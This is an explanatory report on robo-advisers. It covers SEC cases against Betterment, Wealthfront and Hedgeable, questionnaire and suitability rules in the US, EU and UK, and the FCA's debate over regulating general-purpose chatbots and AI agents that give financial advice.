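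Betterment told clients that its software looked for losses every day. In January 2016, it started checking each account only every other trading day, to limit the volume of trades, but some of its marketing still promised daily checks until 2019. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) also found undisclosed limits on harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's portfolios with those of other managers. Two coding errors had switched the service off for clients who had turned it on. The last column divides the lost tax benefits by the number of clients or accounts affected:

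| Problem | Clients or accounts that lost money | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every other day | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Limits for combined portfolios | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Coding errors | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

Betterment paid a $9 million penalty into a fund for the affected clients, more than twice their estimated losses. The company said the problems affected less than 1% of the losses it had harvested and that the median payment would be under $100, according to PLANADVISER's *Betterment Pays SEC $9M for Misstatements Regarding Tax Loss Harvesting*.

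Wealthfront told clients from October 2012 to May 2016 that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that the software did not do this, and that at least 31% of accounts in the tax-loss harvesting programme had wash sales. The cost to most clients was probably small, because wash sales made up about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, and a wash sale usually postpones the tax benefit rather than eliminating it. A client with $2,000 of harvested losses and a tax rate of 25% would, on average, have had less than $12 of tax savings postponed.

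Wealthfront paid $250,000. The SEC also faulted it for paying bloggers about $97,000, without the required disclosures, to bring in clients, and for retweeting praise from its employees and investors without disclosing their interest.

### Hedgeable's performance figures

Hedgeable, a small New York robo-adviser with $81 million under management, advertised that its clients had earned 4.2% a year over 2014 and 2015, while clients of two competitors had lost 0.53% a year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) found that both figures were totals for the two years. The yearly figures were 2.07% and −0.27%, so correcting this mistake alone cut Hedgeable's lead from 4.7 percentage points a year to 2.3.

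Even the corrected figures were unreliable. Hedgeable had counted only 22 accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, leaving out 1,104 others, because it required each account to have been open for the full calendar year. Clients with poor returns were more likely to leave, so this probably raised the average. Hedgeable also had no record of what its competitors' clients had earned, so it estimated their returns from the portfolios it saw while signing up on the competitors' websites, and it was wrong about how one competitor weighted and rebalanced its portfolios.

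The SEC did not estimate how much clients lost by relying on the comparison. Hedgeable paid $80,000. Emperor Investments, another robo-adviser, later paid $25,000 over misleading performance claims and undisclosed payments to bloggers (InvestmentNews' *SEC fines robo-adviser Emperor Investments for false disclosures* (2021)). More recent marketing cases include those against two advisers that made false claims about their use of AI (The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Settles Charges with Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations*).

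### Auditing software and auditing people

In principle, software is easier to audit than a human adviser. An auditor can submit answers for thousands of invented clients, change one answer at a time and see whether the holdings of cash or in-house funds rise without good reason. Nobody could question a human adviser that often, and the adviser might answer differently when watched. Scherer and Lehner tested one large US robo-adviser in much this way.

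A case from September 2026 supports this argument. Zoe Financial matches people with human advisers, using a questionnaire and an algorithm. It earned more when clients chose advisers who used its own investment platform. Almazora (2026), in *SEC fines Zoe Financial $450K over undisclosed referral conflict*, reports that the algorithm did not factor in which advisers used the platform. But Zoe's salespeople often knew which ones did, and they frequently suggested advisers themselves. About 46% of the clients who hired an adviser from Zoe's network chose someone the algorithm had not originally proposed. Zoe has since barred salespeople from recommending advisers themselves.

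The Betterment case shows that software errors can last for years. One coding error lasted from April 2016 to January 2019, and another from November 2015 to June 2018. Betterment discovered both only after a client or an outside adviser asked about particular accounts. When SEC staff asked which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting, Betterment could not tell them for March 2016 to October 2017 because it had not kept accurate records. In July 2017 it adopted a policy for checking changes to its algorithms, but its engineers and compliance staff lacked adequate procedures for keeping each other informed until 2021.

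An audit of the code alone would also have missed the main problem at Ally, which was that the company kept 30% of every account of this type in cash partly to replace its fee. The code would have revealed the 30% figure, which should have prompted questions, but an auditor would have had to know how the managers made the decision to establish the reason for it. Clients can do little auditing themselves, since most of the algorithms are proprietary.

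Human advisers can give bad advice without meaning to exploit anyone. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money much as their clients did. They traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds to cheap index funds. Many continued to do so after leaving the industry, which suggests that they believed their own advice. Disclosing a conflict of interest would not correct such mistakes, but software that buys index funds and rebalances by rule avoids most of them.

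But software also depends on its designers' beliefs. If they overestimate the return on shares, every client will hold too many shares, whereas human advisers' mistakes vary from one adviser to another. The Canadian study also doesn't show that human advisers' conflicts are harmless. In 2025, two firms agreed to pay more than $25 million between them after giving clients misleading information about employees' financial incentives to enrol clients in fee-charging programmes, according to The 40 Act Blog (2025).

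These cases cannot show whether software or people cheat clients more often, because they include only what the SEC found and chose to pursue. Fees are easier to compare. On a $100,000 account, a human adviser who charges 1% costs $750 a year more than a robo-adviser that charges 0.25%. To justify the higher fee, the human adviser would have to provide at least that much extra value, for instance by planning the client's taxes or persuading them to pay off expensive debt.

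## What regulators have required and found

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no separate law for robo-advisers. Their regulators apply the rules for human advisers, with extra guidance on questionnaires and algorithms. An adviser that only matches a client's stated attitude to risk does not meet any of these rules.

### The client's profile and the client's interest

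An American robo-adviser normally owes its clients a *fiduciary duty*, an obligation to put their interests ahead of its own. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC divided this into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's finances, experience and goals. The duty of loyalty requires it to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The SEC's cases over cash at Schwab and Ally were based on poor disclosure of such conflicts.

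In the EU, the central test is *suitability*. MiFID II, which has governed European investment firms since 2018, also requires firms to act in their clients' best interests, but its detailed rules set three conditions for a recommendation: it must meet the client's objectives, including their tolerance for risk; the client must be financially able to bear the losses; and the client must have enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If no investment meets all three, the firm may not recommend one.

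An adviser can meet the conditions on both tolerance and losses by working out the largest holding of shares that the client's risk aversion supports and the largest that the client's capacity for loss supports, then recommending no more than the smaller. Suppose a client has a γ of 2, which implies 98% in shares, but cannot afford to lose more than 10%. With the market figures used so far, the portfolio returns 3% − 27% × w in a year two standard deviations below the average, where w is the fraction in shares. The loss reaches 10% when w is 48%, so 48% is the limit. The cost formula counts this limit as a cost of 0.63% a year because it leaves out the benefit of staying solvent.

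The UK kept the suitability test when it left the EU, and in July 2023 it added the Consumer Duty. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes the duty as requiring firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, through products that meet their needs and offer fair value. Firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm, but the FCA does not count a loss as foreseeable harm if the firm reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted the risk.

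The next table applies the three standards to two clients. Ana, from the earlier example, has a γ of 4 and will lose her workshop if she can't repay a loan next year. Carl has a γ of 12 and ample savings, and he won't need the money for 30 years.

| Standard | Ana | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| US fiduciary duty | An adviser that never asks about debts and goals probably does not understand her well enough to advise her | The adviser can explain what his caution costs, but the goals are his |
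| EU suitability | The firm may not recommend 49% in shares, because she can't bear the loss | The firm may not recommend more risk than he tolerates, however much he could afford |
| UK Consumer Duty | Losing the workshop is a foreseeable harm unless she understood and accepted the risk | The firm should make sure he understands what inflation does to cash over 30 years |

All three standards therefore let a client's circumstances override a preference for high risk much more readily than a preference for low risk. This is consistent with the arithmetic of estimation errors, in which too much risk usually harms a client more than too little. Clients who disagree can still take more risk. In the EU, Ana could buy the shares herself without advice, and many American robo-advisers let clients choose a portfolio other than the one recommended.

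American law gives robo-advisers another reason to treat clients as individuals. If thousands of people hold the same portfolio under one manager, the law may treat the arrangement as an investment company, like a mutual fund, with much heavier obligations. Robo-advisers can avoid this by managing each account according to the client's finances and goals, accepting reasonable restrictions from the client and contacting the client at least once a year. They can meet these conditions with a short menu of model portfolios, and don't need anything as precise as an estimate of γ.

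### What the questionnaire must do

In 2016 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, published a comparison of what seven robo-advisers recommended for the same 27-year-old saving for retirement. The recommended holdings of shares ranged from 51% to 90%, which under the portfolio rule corresponds to a γ between 3.8 and 2.2. FINRA advised firms to assess a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it, and to consider whether the client should save or pay off debt instead of investing.

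The SEC's staff issued guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. A client who fills in an online form usually can't ask what a question means, and nobody is there to notice a strange answer. The staff therefore asked firms to consider whether their questions were clear, perhaps adding pop-up explanations, and whether the answers gave them enough information to support the advice. The staff also suggested that the software alert clients to contradictory answers, or flag them for an employee to follow up. If a client picks a portfolio other than the recommended one, the staff said, the software could explain why the original might fit better.

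Four years later, SEC examiners reported on their inspections of firms that give advice electronically. Nearly all the firms received a letter listing deficiencies. Some used questionnaires that may have been too short to show what was in a client's best interest. Some did not test whether their software's advice matched clients' objectives. A deficiency can be a minor lapse in paperwork, so the letters do not mean that nearly all the firms gave bad advice. The firms were also not a random sample of the industry.

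British regulators found similar problems. In 2011 the FCA's predecessor reviewed 11 tools that advisers used to measure clients' attitudes to risk and found that nine had weaknesses that could produce flawed results. In 2018 the FCA examined ten automated services and reported that many did not properly assess clients' knowledge, objectives or capacity for loss.

The most detailed instructions come from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators. Its suitability guidelines, in their current form since October 2023, tell firms not to rely on clients' assessments of themselves. ESMA gives examples of better questions:

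| Instead of asking whether the client | The firm can |
|---|---|
| Understands risk and diversification | Show practical examples, such as good and bad scenarios |
| Feels experienced enough | Ask which products the client has traded, how often and how recently |
| Has enough money to invest | Ask about regular income and debts |
| Feels comfortable with risk | Ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period |

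The last of these comes close to measuring γ, but the designer still has to decide how bad a year the client has in mind. Suppose a client would accept a loss of 10%. If the software treats this as the result of a year two standard deviations below the average, it will put 48% in shares, which implies a γ of 4.1. If it assumes three standard deviations, it will put 30% in shares, which implies a γ of 6.5. The question is more concrete than one about feelings, but an adviser could satisfy ESMA with either interpretation.

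ESMA also wants firms to check a client's answers against each other for contradictions, such as little experience with an aggressive attitude to risk, or a cautious attitude with ambitious goals. The firm should contact the client to resolve any that matter. Bakshi and colleagues' tests of language models support that instruction, since one clarifying question removed most of the error.

If the client does not reply, acting on the more cautious answer is usually better. If one answer implies a γ of 2 and the other a γ of 8, and each is equally likely to be right, acting on the cautious answer (8) costs the client 0.69% a year on average, and acting on the bold one (2) costs 2.7%. The best compromise is a γ of 5, which costs 0.55%.

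In its guidelines, ESMA also warns firms not to encourage clients to update a profile just to make a product look suitable. It suggests checking for profiles that change too often or in the days before a purchase. This guards against a salesperson who wants the client to take more risk. It helps less when a frightened client asks to take less risk in a crash, because the client may really have become more risk-averse and ESMA also expects firms to keep profiles up to date.

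### What an adviser may say about performance

If a firm advertised a simulated difference in returns, such as the Belgian robots' median lead over their investors, the SEC's marketing rule would treat the figure as *hypothetical performance* because no real account earned it. This category includes results from applying a strategy to past data. Firms have had to follow the rule since November 2022.

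An American adviser may use hypothetical performance only if it has policies to ensure that the figures are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. It must also give readers enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that advisers generally could not meet these conditions in an advertisement aimed at a mass audience. A robo-adviser could therefore hardly put a simulated spread on its home page. In 2023, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined a firm that had advertised a yearly return of 2,700% by projecting three weeks of hypothetical results. (A gain of 21% in three weeks is enough to produce that figure.)

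The adviser must also show returns net of fees and present them in a fair and balanced way. The Belgian figure leaves out trading costs and an adviser's fee. It would be hard to call an advertisement balanced if it gave the nine-year lead but omitted that the typical robot trailed its investor in two of the three periods.

The rule exempts interactive tools that show clients the likelihood of different outcomes, provided that the adviser explains the method and its limits. The exemption probably does not cover a tool that shows how a robo-adviser would have managed a client's old account, because it replays the past instead of showing a range of possible futures. This may be unfortunate, because such a replay, with risk and costs included, is one of the few comparisons that use the client's own holdings.

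European rules are narrower still. They require simulated past performance to relate to a financial instrument or an index, and to be based on the actual record of the same or a very similar one. A firm can simulate a new index fund from the history of its index, but a robo-adviser that makes a different choice for each client each quarter does not meet this requirement. Firms may not base forecasts of future returns on simulated past returns. When they show actual past returns, they must normally cover at least five years, or the whole record if it is shorter, and warn that past returns are not a reliable guide to future ones.

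These rules protect clients against simulations that exaggerate performance, but they don't require a robo-adviser to publish the comparison clients most need, between what they earned and what they would have earned with their old holdings. Even a firm with thousands of real clients can comply without calculating this.

### Who answers for the algorithm

Under EU rules, a firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for judging suitability. ESMA's guidelines add duties such as documenting how the algorithm is designed, testing the algorithm, controlling who can change it, and suspending the service if an error is likely to produce unsuitable advice. With such controls, Betterment might have found its coding errors before its clients did.

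In May 2024 ESMA issued a statement on AI in retail investment services, reminding firms that their directors remain responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement covers tools from outside suppliers and chatbots that employees use without their managers' knowledge. ESMA asked firms to understand how they use AI, keep records of that use and test the results, particularly where it affects suitability. It also warned about invented answers, biased data and systems too opaque for staff to explain.

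None of this was new law. The EU's AI Act also adds little for robo-advisers, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing but not investment advice.

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, had reached similar conclusions in 2021. It recommended that firms make a named senior manager responsible for AI, test algorithms before and during use, employ people who can question the algorithms, and supervise outside suppliers. These recommendations bind firms only if national regulators adopt them. In a 2025 report, IOSCO listed robo-advice among the common uses of AI in capital markets.

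The UK goes furthest in holding individuals to account. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a named executive can be personally liable for failures in their area. Mills expects this to work well while AI only recommends, but sees a possible gap once systems act on their own, change over time and become harder to explain. An executive who took reasonable steps would have a defence, but nobody has yet defined those steps for such a system. Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, defends relying on this regime and the Consumer Duty, according to International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*.

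Responsibility for errors is clearer than responsibility for conflicts of interest. In July 2023 the SEC proposed that firms eliminate or neutralise any conflict that led their software to put the firm's interests ahead of an investor's. An adviser whose algorithm favoured cash because its bank earned interest on it would have had to change the algorithm, even if it had disclosed the conflict. But the proposal covered any computational method that guides investment behaviour, and critics objected that this could include a simple spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with 13 other proposals. American law still lets clients consent to most conflicts if they understand them.

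The EU has also tried to tackle conflicts of interest through its Retail Investment Strategy. In May 2023, the European Commission proposed partly banning the commissions that product providers pay to sellers. It also proposed requiring advisers to recommend the most cost-efficient of the suitable products with similar features, which would have made an expensive in-house fund hard to justify. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. It keeps commissions legal but subjects them to stricter tests, and adds checks on whether products offer value for money. The new rules have a long transition period, so robo-advisers will work under the current ones for some time.

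### General-purpose chatbots

Someone who doesn't want to fill in a robo-adviser's questionnaire can ask a chatbot what to buy. In a survey the FCA commissioned for Mills, about 26% of UK consumers trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Only about 9% use traditional regulated advice.

The FCA regards these tools as outside its remit, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if it misled them. Given the sample size, the true share who believe it is regulated is probably between 40% and 48%, if the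 respondents were typical of the group.

In the same survey, 73% knew that AI could give inaccurate information. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, for example, told users that they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a British tax-free account with a limit of £20,000, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. But many young investors misunderstand who will compensate them for a mistake, and the common warning that a chatbot may be wrong would not correct that.

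In July 2026, Mills described a problem with regulating chatbots. British law regulates activities, whatever the technology. A firm needs authorisation to recommend an investment based on a person's circumstances, but not to provide general information. A chatbot can start with general information and, as the user mentions a salary, a mortgage and a fear of losses, end up giving something much like advice. Mills also notes that authorised firms complain that this is unfair, because they cannot give the same personal help without meeting the full requirements.

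Authorised firms have a newer option, *targeted support*, which lets them make recommendations designed for groups of people with common characteristics, without the full assessment that personal advice requires. This is almost the opposite of copying an individual's risk preference, but clients may lose less than that suggests, because in Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment one standard portfolio would have served most people nearly as well as a personal one. In December 2026 the FCA updated its rules and guidance to help firms support hundreds of thousands more people (*Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions*, 2026).

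One of Mills's seven recommendations was to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the line between activities that need authorisation and those that don't. The FCA was to consider within three to six months whether the perimeter should include general-purpose AI models, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. Six months from publication on 6 July is early January 2027. The FCA can only recommend a change, because the Treasury sets the perimeter.

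The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. It was building six of the seven recommendations into its existing work, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports. Rusu asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" but set no deadline. The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice for authorised firms, which add no new requirements. The poor practices Rusu described included tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or do less than promised, according to Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*.

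Some critics think that chatbots are already breaking the law. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny", while accepting that the law is complicated. The statute gives the argument some support. Anyone who, as a business, advises investors on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment needs authorisation, whatever else their product is for. Since 2018 most authorised firms have needed permission to advise only when they make a personal recommendation. The wider definition still applies to everyone else, so on paper the test is stricter for an AI company than for a bank.

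There are real arguments on the other side. A court would have to decide whether a company "advises" when its software produces an answer that no employee has seen, whether selling a general subscription makes financial advice part of the company's business, and whether British law applies to a provider based abroad. A chatbot that explains what an index fund is, or compares two kinds of pension, is not giving regulated advice, however the law is read.

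Three days after Rusu's speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate a change in legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA also plans no extra rules for AI, because it thinks existing frameworks deal with many of the risks and leave firms freer to adapt. This is a reasonable reply to people who want new laws, but it doesn't address Fatchett's complaint about how the FCA interprets existing law.

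If an authorised robo-adviser puts Ana's loan money into shares without asking about her debts, she can complain to an ombudsman and may receive compensation. She can't do this if a general-purpose chatbot gives her the same advice, although consumer law may sometimes help. In another FCA survey, of 5,026 consumers in April 2026, only 40% understood this, according to EconoTimes.

Regulating chatbots would not by itself make their advice good. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a company that sells investor-profiling software, says firms will need "auditable suitability logic" and a genuine understanding of the client (from International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*). The models that Bakshi and colleagues tested would have difficulty meeting that standard without changes, because altering one answer about risk changed their recommendations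 so much.

### Software that acts for the client

Mills places AI systems on a scale by what the person still does. At one end, the person operates a tool. In the middle, AI recommends and the person decides, or AI prepares an action and the person approves it. At the other end, AI acts continuously within agreed limits and the person only observes.

Robo-advisers have worked near that far end for more than a decade. The French service sends an alert and waits for the saver to trade, so the client is an approver. When a service rebalances automatically, the client is an observer. Mills thinks the Consumer Duty is harder to apply at this stage, because a single consent at the start may not cover thousands of later decisions, and harm can occur before the client notices. Ordinary rebalancing raises this problem only mildly, since the client has agreed to a fixed target and can check it. Software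 that revised its estimate of γ from a client's spending or conversations, and then traded on the new estimate, would raise it fully.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out in November 2026 what the regulator expects of firms, technology companies and social media platforms that develop AI agents. It wants firms to communicate transparently with consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*). Four UK regulators agree that existing rules apply to AI agents, Financial Institutions News reports, and the FCA expects firms that use them to comply with the Consumer Duty.

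Mills also warns that if many firms use similar models to recommend investments, their clients may all trade in the same direction at once and make a market fall worse, a risk that no single firm can see. The Belgian robots are a possible example, because their forecasts turned negative together in 2008. If they had managed large amounts of real money, their selling would have pushed prices down further, and they could not all have sold at the simulated prices.

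### Whether clients end up better off

No regulator appears to have published a test of whether clients do better with a robo-adviser than without one. The SEC's examiners checked disclosures, questionnaires and controls, and their 2021 findings include no comparison with clients' previous holdings. The British reviews also looked mainly at how firms assess and inform their clients. The FCA's 2026 surveys measured what people believe about AI and whether they would use it.

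The Consumer Duty comes closest to requiring such a test. Firms must monitor their customers' outcomes, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. But firms don't have to publish those results, and they can choose measures, such as complaints or satisfaction, that show little about welfare. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, people were about as satisfied with bad advice as with good.

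FCA economists took part in the only relevant experiment regulators have run, the randomised trial of debt-repayment software by Chak and colleagues. Nobody has run a similar trial of investment advice, where the best choice depends on the client's attitude to risk, unlike in the debt trial.

The FCA already lets firms test AI on real customers under its supervision, in a programme described in its *AI in financial services* (2026). A robo-adviser in that programme could offer its service to a random half of applicants immediately and to the rest a year later. The trial could show whether clients who got the service first paid less in fees, held better-diversified portfolios, and kept money they would soon need out of shares, though a year is far too short to compare returns.
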